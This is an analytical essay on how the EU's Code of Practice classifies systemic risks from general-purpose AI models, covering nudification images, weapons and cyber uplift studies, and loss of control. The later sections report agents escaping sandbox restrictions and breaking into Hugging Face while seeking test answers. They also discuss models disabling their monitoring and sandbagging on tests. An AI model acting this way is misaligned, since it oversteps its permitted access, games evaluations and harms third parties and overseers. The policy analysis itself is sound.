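AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual picture without their consent. In late December 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, gained a picture-editing feature on the social media platform X, and users asked it to undress women and girls. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports on 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January. In 53 percent of them, people wore minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those people were women. Two percent of the images showed people who appeared to be under 18. According to Euronews (2026), the tool generated millions of sexualised images within weeks. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, puts the number at more than 3 million.

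Suppose a signatory has a model that can edit photographs in this way. The Code covers the model only if it is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) notes that other image generators therefore escape these safeguards. If the Code applies, the signatory has to put intimate images on its list of candidate risks, because Appendix 1.1 names them, and then check them against the three essential characteristics.

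The hardest question is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that undressing services are easy to find on Telegram, Discord and similar platforms, and Hacker and colleagues also point to image models that were never at the frontier. If these tools produce pictures as convincing as those from an advanced model, the advanced model adds convenience but no new danger.

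Whether there is an impact on the Union market depends on how the provider interprets "market". If the market includes the protection of fundamental rights, millions of sexualised images of real people very likely count as an impact. On a purely economic reading, the provider would have to find commercial effects, such as victims who stop working in public or businesses that leave a platform.

Propagation is easier to show, because if other firms build photo apps on the model, each app may inherit its ability to undress people in photos. In this respect, intimate images fit the definition better than a biological attack does.

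The provider then considers the six contributing characteristics:

| Contributing characteristic | Does it fit intimate images? |
|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Partly. Better models make more realistic fakes, but once a fake looks real, further progress adds little. |
| Grows with reach | Yes. AI Forensics notes that Grok's images were one click away from more than 500 million users. |
| Materialises rapidly | Yes. Users made millions of images before X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. |
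| Triggers other risks | Possibly. About a third of the public figures in the sample were politicians, so the images might also deter people from politics. |
| Hard to reverse | Yes. Platforms can block copies of known images, but they can't delete copies that people have already saved. |
| Few actors or events, large impact | Unclear. Many people requested the images, but one company's launch of one feature made them possible. |

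Most of these support treating the risk as systemic, but the answer still depends on specificity, and two providers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

One might argue that AI models could already undress people in images. On this view, the Grok case produced so many images because of weak safeguards and a huge audience, and an older image model on the same platform would have caused much the same harm. Intimate images would then be a serious problem for criminal law and platform regulation to handle, and the provider would leave them off its list of systemic risks.

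Another provider might describe the risk more narrowly, as the risk that anyone can turn a single photograph into a realistic sexual video with a one-line request. If only the most advanced models do this well, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider could add that the harm is severe and that, under the recital on interpretation, providers should consider severity when in doubt.

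Both arguments are reasonable, and they differ mainly in how the provider describes the candidate. The Code doesn't specify how broad that description should be. A broad one, such as "fake nude images", makes it easier to find an older tool that does the same thing, while a narrow one makes it easier to find something new. A provider could abuse either choice.

The Code's recital on precaution, under which signatories consider current trends, doesn't settle the matter either. More people will probably use image tools, which would increase the risk's reach. But smaller models will probably also catch up with today's leading ones, which would make the risk less specific to the most advanced models.

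A provider whose model runs inside a large platform has one more reason to leave the risk out, because Recital 118 of the AI Act places models embedded in very large platforms under the risk management rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) examines whether the DSA applies to Grok. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA in January 2026. But this reason applies only to what happens on the platform, and AI Forensics pointed out at the time that the DSA didn't cover Grok's own website and mobile app.

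### Does a signatory have to list intimate images?

AI Forensics argues that xAI committed itself to identifying risks from intimate images when it signed the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. Seck and Maier instead write that providers must consider these images but can decide whether to include them among the risks they assess and mitigate.

Seck and Maier's reading is closer to the text. AI Forensics cites Appendix 1.4, which lists the specified risks, but the passage is in Appendix 1.1, which gives examples for compiling candidate risks. If the passage were in Appendix 1.4, AI Forensics would be right and xAI would have no choice.

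However, the provider has to base its decision on its analysis of the risk's nature and sources, and Measure 7.3 requires it to describe the identification process in its report to the AI Office. The Office can therefore check whether the provider considered intimate images and whether its reasons make sense. The public may never learn this, because signatories publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises the Code for this limited transparency.

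A decision to leave a risk out also isn't final. The provider repeats the full process before it releases a new model and whenever it has reason to think its earlier assessment no longer holds. If a signatory had dismissed intimate images in November 2025, it would have had to consider the Grok case the next time it ran the process. A signatory may also have to report an incident involving a risk it left out. Under Measure 9.3, it has 15 days from learning that its model was involved to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

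In May 2026, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to address part of the problem separately by banning AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports. The ban applies to systems, so it doesn't determine whether the model inside them poses a systemic risk.

### What every risk on the list requires

Once a risk is on the list, the provider handles it in mostly the same way whether it identified the risk itself or took it from the four specified risks. Under Measure 2.2, the provider first writes scenarios for how the risk could materialise. For intimate images, one scenario might describe a stalker who uses a photo app built on the model, and another a group that targets a female politician before an election.

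The provider then tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, which must include open-ended testing in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Independent external evaluators must take part unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions, or the provider can't find anyone qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

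Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be purely qualitative, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or it can use numbers, such as a 1 to 2 percent chance per year of damage between €500 million and €1 billion. Money is a poor measure of the harm to victims of intimate image abuse, so a provider can describe that harm in words instead.

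The provider monitors the model after release and sends the AI Office a report of its results. The report must compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

A provider that rejects a candidate risk does not have to develop scenarios or run evaluations specifically for it, or estimate it under Measure 3.4. The provider can therefore reject a candidate for lack of specificity before estimating its probability or severity, even though the Act defines risk by those two factors.

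### What changes for a specified risk

The drafters have already decided that the four specified risks are systemic, while the provider decides this for other candidates. According to Appendix 1.4, they derived the four from the five types of harm and considered the nature and sources of the risks, as well as international approaches. A signatory therefore can't remove weapons from its list by arguing that its model has little biological capability. It has to test the model, and if the model performs as poorly as expected, the signatory can conclude that the risk is low and acceptable.

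The same applies to an outdated model that is still in the systemic-risk class because of its training compute. Its provider could argue that none of its capabilities are high-impact any more, which might remove many candidate risks from the list, but the four specified risks would stay.

Measure 4.1 also has stricter rules for deciding whether a specified risk is acceptable. The provider must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on what the model can do. In cyber offence, for instance, a provider might set one tier at exploiting known flaws in small programs and the next at breaking into well-protected networks through previously unknown flaws. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so a provider whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

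Tiers may also include propensities, risk estimates and other measures, but they must include capabilities. This applies even to loss of control, although that risk depends heavily on how a model tends to behave.

Tiers are the default for other systemic risks too, but a provider may use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. They might not suit fake intimate images, for example. If many models can already make convincing ones, capability tiers don't help to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. A more useful criterion might be how often testers get such an image past the safeguards. The provider could then refuse to release the model if more than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

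This choice also affects the provider's framework. For each tier, the provider must describe in the framework which safeguards it would need once a model reaches that tier. For each risk with tiers, it must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Neither requirement applies to risks with other criteria. The AI Office can see in advance how a company expects its models' cyber skills to develop and what it plans to do about them, but it may get no such forecast for intimate images or discrimination.

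The provider must justify whichever criteria it uses, add a safety margin, and judge both the overall risk and each risk separately. The margin allows for capabilities that tests may have missed and safeguards that someone might circumvent. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

The Code lets the provider decide which systemic risks are acceptable. CSET sees an advantage in the requirement to set criteria beforehand, because a company can't easily raise its tolerance shortly before a release. ALLAI, which took part in the drafting, objects in its *GPAI Code of Practice* that commercial companies should not make this decision, and that no systemic risk is acceptable.

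ALLAI's second claim is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but not to eliminate them. Its objection to companies setting the limits is more convincing, because a provider has a financial interest in a generous limit. The AI Office receives the provider's reasons and can challenge them, but the Code contains no limits of its own for the Office to compare with the provider's.

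ALLAI also welcomes the final text because it believes the Code no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary. This is true of the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, where fundamental rights rank equally with public health and security. But unless it falls under harmful manipulation, a risk to fundamental rights can still be excluded if it fails the specificity test. If it passes, the provider may be able to assess it without tiers.

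## What do the specified risks of weapons and cyber-attacks cover?

Two of the four specified risks involve people using a model to harm others. In Appendix 1.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues describe them as risks from "enabling" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents and from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".

Both entries cover models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they achieve, and either contribution is enough. A model lowers barriers if it lets someone with no laboratory training make a weapon, or someone who can't program break into a company's network. It increases impact if it lets people who could already attack do more damage. For example, a gang of hackers that used to attack one company at a time might attack fifty.

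The entries introduce these two tests with the words "This includes", so the tests are probably a minimum and don't exhaust the definitions.

### Accidents, scale and sophistication

The CBRN entry covers accidents, which the cyber entry doesn't mention. Suppose a researcher at an ordinary laboratory asks a model how to store a dangerous pathogen, gets a wrong answer, and people outside the building fall ill. Nobody acted maliciously, so the test about barriers to entry doesn't fit. The entry's opening words still cover the case, although it is a little odd to say that bad advice "enables" an accident.

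A provider that wants to assess accidents needs different evaluations from those used for weapons. Questions about weapons test whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but the laboratory accident happens because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly and answers anyway. The Code's list of risk sources covers both, since it includes CBRN capabilities as well as unreliable performance and a tendency to make things up.

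The entry also covers every stage from design and development to acquisition, release and use, and help with a single stage can be enough to fall under it. Because the text refers to "weapons or materials", it covers stolen radioactive material even if the thief never makes a weapon from it.

Cyber offence is narrower, because the attacks have to be both large-scale and sophisticated. Read literally, the definition excludes fraudulent emails sent to a million people, which take little skill, and a clever break-in at one accountant's office, which harms few people. It mentions critical systems such as power grids as possible targets, but attacks on them must also meet both conditions. An attack on one grid may count as large-scale because so many people lose their electricity.

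It is also unclear whether "sophisticated" refers to the technique of an attack or the skill of the attacker. If it refers to skill, the definition would exclude elaborate attacks that a beginner can launch with one instruction to a model, even though these are the cases in which the model has lowered the barriers most. It makes more sense to judge the technique.

A provider can still add mass email fraud to its list through its own search for systemic risks, if the fraud passes the specificity test. It is also unclear whether a model "enables" an attack that no human wanted. OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and loss of control describes that case at least as well as the cyber-attack risk does.

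### Significantly more than what?

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the difference a model makes to what someone can achieve. To decide whether the uplift is significant, a provider needs a baseline of what the person could have done without the model, but Appendix 1.4 doesn't contain one.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt some harmful task. Without any AI, 20 of them succeed. With an internet search, which now often returns an answer written by AI, 25 succeed. With the AI models already on the market, 50 succeed, and with a new model, 55. The new model's uplift is then 2.75-fold compared with no AI, 2.2-fold compared with a search, and 1.1-fold compared with existing models. A provider could call the same model's uplift significant compared with no AI and negligible compared with existing models.

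Each baseline has a drawback. Comparing the newest model with having no AI at all credits it with everything that older models could already do. The internet search baseline changes over time because search engines keep adding AI features. A comparison with existing models, which people in the field call marginal risk, can hide a large change that happens in small steps. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the rate about 2.5-fold.

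The Code does compare models with each other elsewhere, for narrower purposes. Measure 3.1 suggests that providers look at what other models on the market can do. Under Appendix 2, a provider may skip some work, such as evaluation by outsiders, if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" and there is no other reason to expect more risk. The security commitment exempts models that are weaker than a model anyone can download. The drafters included no such comparison in the definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence, though they knew how to write one.

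Under the Act's definition, two equally good frontier models both have high-impact capabilities. If each provider used the other's model as its baseline, neither model would count as lowering any barriers, and both assessments would leave out the risk even though an attacker could use either model. A comparison with weaker models fits the Act better, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. This leaves open how much weaker the baseline models should be.

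The case for counting models that anyone can download is stronger, because nobody can withdraw them. An attacker could still use them even if a provider decided not to release a new model. But the provider has to estimate the probability and severity of harm under Measure 3.4, not just the change since the last release, so a risk can be unacceptable even if the newest model added little to it.

The dispute about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was partly about which models to compare it with. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both could be right, because a model can be far ahead of those from a year earlier and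 level with a rival from the same spring.

### A trial with 153 novices

The Code's examples of evaluation methods include human uplift studies, in which one group works with an AI model and another works without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public uplift study in a biology laboratory. It recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

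The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with only the internet and 77 to work with both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand, and nobody received laboratory training except in safety. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

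To get a control group without AI, the researchers had to block AI websites and even the AI summaries in search engines. Their baseline is therefore the internet of a few years ago, and few attackers today would be limited to that.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The statistical interval for AI's effect runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

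The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices manage such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would manage it with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 26. Under their model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 percent.

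Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. The task with the clearest difference was growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the AI models more didn't do better at growing cells.

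### Does 1.4-fold count as "significantly"?

The trial found no statistically significant difference in its main measure, but this doesn't establish whether the effect is significant in the Code's sense. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, while "significantly" in a legal text means something closer to "substantially". Statistical significance depends partly on the size of the trial, so a large effect can fail to reach it in a small trial and a tiny effect can reach it in a very large one.

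A best estimate of 1.4-fold is a weak basis for saying that AI significantly lowers the barriers. More than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the core tasks. Multiplying the uplift across the several tasks an attacker has to complete would exaggerate the effect, because the people who succeed at one task are often the same people who succeed at the next. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give almost 2.9-fold, but the estimate for all three core tasks together was 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

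However, the severity of an attack also matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful attack would kill a million people and that the chance of one in a given year were 1 in 10,000. A 1.4-fold increase in that chance would add an average of 40 deaths a year, while the same increase in a risk of minor damage would hardly matter. The Code's recital on interpretation refers to severity as well as probability, so it supports a lower bar for biological weapons than for most other harms. But the trial doesn't show how success at laboratory tasks translates into the probability of an attack.

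The upper end of the interval also matters because the Code requires a safety margin, and a 2.6-fold increase would be much harder to dismiss. A provider that relied on the trial alone could therefore say it had found no clear evidence of a significant effect, but it could not claim to have ruled one out.

The trial also doesn't cover everything in the definition. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, so the participants didn't have to acquire them. The trial included only novices, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model increases the impact trained biologists could achieve. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

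The trial's results may not hold for later models. The participants used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in August of that year. The models often made mistakes when participants asked which materials to order. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, the benefit could be larger, but the trial did not measure by how much. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

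Results from written tests were more alarming. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, a British government report from December 2025 found that some models outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and made advanced laboratory expertise accessible to laypeople. One explanation for the gap, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A provider that used only written tests would probably overestimate the uplift for novices, though its estimate might still be right for people who know the field.

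### Simulated attacks on company networks

For cyber offence, the best-known evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind that report. AISI builds "ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a complete attack. In 2026, models went from completing none of these ranges to completing the hardest one in every uninterrupted run.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version also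 completed Cooling Tower, which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and didn't plant any route for the attacker to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

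| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted run |
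| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models an objective and no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### From a simulated network to a real one

These results are good evidence that the models can carry out sophisticated attacks, but weaker evidence that they could do so against real companies, because the tests were easier in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team to notice the attack and respond. A mistake in its network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so the runs don't show whether they could have got in from outside. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easier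 still, since they simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker can already access.

Other limits of the tests may have led AISI to underestimate the models. Better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, as the NCSC's Peter Haigh points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, though he doesn't regard the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

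Scores can also mislead when a model takes a shortcut the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A provider therefore has to read the records of individual runs before it treats a score as evidence of skill.

Zero Energy is relevant to barriers to entry, though it isn't an uplift study like the biology trial. AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker. But if a model needs only an objective and $168 of computing, its user needs very little skill for that part of the attack. The user would still have to get into the network, get past the model's safeguards and avoid the defenders.

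The evidence on scale is more indirect. At the median price, 100 runs would cost about $16,800, which is little for a criminal group. But applying that figure to real attacks assumes that 100 real networks are as easy to attack as the simulated one and that nobody stops the attacks once the first victims raise the alarm. A range with a single network can't test either assumption.

The baseline problem is particularly clear here. GPT-6.2 Astra is a large step up from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July and which failed every time. But it is no more successful than GPT-6 Astra, which was already available, because both completed the range whenever a run reached its end. It is only faster and cheaper, with a median cost of $168 instead of $429. On a strict marginal-risk view, OpenAI could describe the uplift from GPT-6.2 Astra as modest, even though the model can do what no model could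 do the previous summer.

AISI found in July 2026 that the best models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was about seven months on the ranges, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, though AISI treats that figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Haigh expects downloadable models to reach the level of the Astra models during 2027. A provider that uses downloadable models as its baseline would then measure a much smaller uplift for the same product, even though the danger to companies would have grown.

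### The providers' own thresholds

The Code requires providers to use capability tiers for specified risks but lets each provider define them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such thresholds in their safety frameworks.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

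The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using connected equipment, without a human.

In biology, the lower thresholds correspond fairly well to the Code's test of lower barriers, and the higher ones to its test of greater impact, but the match is incomplete. If a model helped trained biologists make a known weapon twice as deadly, this could be a significant increase in impact under the Code. The model might still reach neither CB-1 nor CB-2 on these grounds, because the weapon isn't new and the users aren't novices. The thresholds also concern deliberate attacks, so they don't help much with accidents. CB-1 and CB-2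 don't cover radiological and nuclear risks, which need separate treatment.

Unlike the Code, OpenAI's threshold for novices includes a baseline. It compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which is close to a comparison with no AI. Because the baseline doesn't rise with each new model, a series of small improvements can't go unnoticed. Anthropic's wording, like the Code's, uses "significantly" without fixing a date for comparison.

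The cyber levels follow the Code's two tests less closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes High as the level at which a model could help with complex intrusions or with exploits for previously unknown flaws. In the 2025 framework, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. The Critical level includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

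Both levels depend mainly on how much the model can do by itself. More autonomy can lower the barriers for a beginner and let an experienced group attack more targets, so a model that reaches either level could meet both of the Code's tests. But a model that mainly advises skilled hackers might greatly increase their impact without much autonomy, and these levels are less suited to detecting that.

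OpenAI classes both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the models' behaviour in AISI's Zero Energy range supports this classification. Critical is the highest tier in the 2025 framework, so under the Code's rule on tiers OpenAI needs a higher one for cyber offence. It also needs a harder test than Zero Energy to measure that tier, because a range that a model completes every time can't show how much more the model could do.

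## What do the specified risks of loss of control and harmful manipulation cover?

In Appendix 1.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Weapons and cyber-attack risks usually involve someone who deliberately uses a model to do harm, but loss of control doesn't require such a person. Harmful manipulation, the fourth specified risk, usually does involve a human user, but the damage is to what people believe and decide.

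### A condition without a victim

The definition of loss of control describes a relationship between people and a model, without specifying a victim, an injury or a minimum scale. But Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a provider has to work out what the model would do after control fails and who would be harmed, as well as how likely the failure is. If a model on an isolated laboratory computer keeps running after a shutdown command but does nothing else, humans have lost control but nobody is hurt. The same failure in a model that helps to run a power grid could leave a city without electricity.

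Because the Code puts "or" between the three abilities, losing any one of them is enough to count as loss of control. A model that no longer follows instructions can therefore qualify even if its operator can still switch it off. The word "reliably" lowers the bar further, since people don't have to lose all influence over the model. A shutdown command that works 99 times out of 100 might be reliable enough for a recipe app but not for the power grid, and the Code gives no figure for either.

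It is also unclear which humans have to lose control. When a company lets anyone download a model, it can no longer shut down every copy, but each user can shut down their own. When someone steals a model, the provider no longer controls the stolen copy, but the thief does. If "humans" means people in general, neither case is in itself a loss of control. This is the better reading, because otherwise every downloadable model would be an example of the risk as soon as it was released.

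### Two equally capable models

The Code lists several possible sources of loss of control. Some are capabilities, such as self-replication and building other AI models without human help. Others are propensities, such as power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. Deception is both, because a model must be able to deceive and also do it. The Code's glossary gives the example of a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately performs badly.

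Because a provider's systemic risk tiers have to include only capabilities, they can miss a large difference between two models.

Suppose testers tell two models, A and B, to switch off the software that monitors them, and each succeeds in 30 out of 100 attempts. A tier based on this capability puts them at the same level. The testers then give both models a large number of ordinary office tasks without mentioning the monitoring. Model A tries to switch it off in one task out of 100,000, and model B in one out of 1,000. If both still succeed in 30 percent of their attempts, A escapes monitoring about 3 times in a million tasks and B about 300 times, even though they are in the same tier.

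There are still good reasons to start with capabilities. A lack of capability limits the risk whatever the model tends to do, since a model that keeps trying to escape monitoring but never succeeds does little damage. Propensities are also harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and they depend on the setting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the propensity to compromise infrastructure in one evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. A provider that measured propensity only in that setting could badly underestimate the risk elsewhere.

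Capabilities can therefore show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but not that a strong model is safe. For models as strong as A and B, the provider needs to know what they tend to do. The Code allows evaluations to cover propensities, and the estimate of probability under Measure 3.4 should be much higher for B. But a provider could still define its tiers by capability alone and plan the same safeguards for both models.

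### Is the risk too speculative?

One objection to listing loss of control is that the risk is speculative. There is no long record of accidents from which to calculate its probability, and much of the early evidence came from artificial tests. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) notes that some models had shown an ability to plot and deceive, "at least in test scenarios". A model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to elicit resistance might never do so in ordinary use. Providers that spend time on such scenarios also have less time for harms that people already suffer.

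The case for listing loss of control is partly legal. Article 3(65) covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones, and Recital 110 mentions loss of control. The risk is also more clearly linked to high-impact capabilities than many other risks are, because a model must be good at planning and acting alone before it can evade the people in charge of it. Lawmakers elsewhere have addressed it too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate.

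Waiting for a record of serious accidents before looking for loss of control is risky for a practical reason. A manufacturer can recall a car with faulty brakes, but people who have lost control of a model would also have lost the abilities they need to recall or repair it.

The objection is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, such as a 0.3 percent chance per year that humans permanently lose control of a model, but a weaker reason to leave the risk off the list. Listing the risk only obliges providers to assess it, and they can conclude that it is low. Stix and colleagues also distinguish degrees of loss of control, and smaller failures can provide evidence long before a catastrophe. One such failure occurred outside a simulated company in July 2026.

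### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models ran as agents with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. They were supposed to work without internet access, and most were supposed to work alone.

The agents found ways around these restrictions. They exchanged messages, reached the internet and looked for answers to their tasks on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it discovered that its own agents were responsible.

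Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to help them pass the test, and that a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents already had the correct answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found the answer. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

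Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. One of OpenAI's teams saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what these meant.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the incident. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour developed during training has had less outside scrutiny.

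### Loss of control or cyber offence?

Whether this was a loss of control depends on which of the three abilities in the definition is considered. OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably, since they left their tasks and attacked a company unrelated to those tasks. It could still modify the models, and nothing in its account suggests that they resisted retraining.

Whether OpenAI lost the ability to shut down the model is harder to judge. Once it understood what was going on, it began stopping the test runs, and this worked. But for more than a week it didn't know that it needed to. One could argue that people can't "reliably" shut down a model if they don't notice in time that it is out of control. The opposite view is that OpenAI still had the ability to shut the model down but failed to supervise it. The second view fits the word "ability" more naturally.

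Since losing one ability is enough, the incident fits the definition because people failed to direct the agents. This reading needs a limit, because it would also cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200, which nobody would call a systemic risk. The limit has to come from the severity of the harm, which the entry doesn't mention. An intrusion into another company's servers is far more serious than an overlong answer, but far less serious than a permanent loss of control over a powerful model. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and treats it as evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible.

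Cyber offence fits less well. The attack was sophisticated, since the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. But it is doubtful that it was large-scale, because it mainly affected one company and the agents obtained little private data. The bigger difficulty is the word "enabling", because the models didn't enable anyone else's attack, and there was no malicious actor for whom they could have lowered the barriers.

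Even so, the incident is evidence of a capability that matters for assessing cyber offence, as well as an example of a partial loss of control. If agents can break into a company while trying to pass a test, someone who wanted to attack that company could use them to do it.

The distinction affects which safeguards a provider chooses. A provider can guard against criminals by vetting its users and training the model to refuse suspicious requests. Neither safeguard would have stopped an attack that nobody requested, but monitoring might have. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

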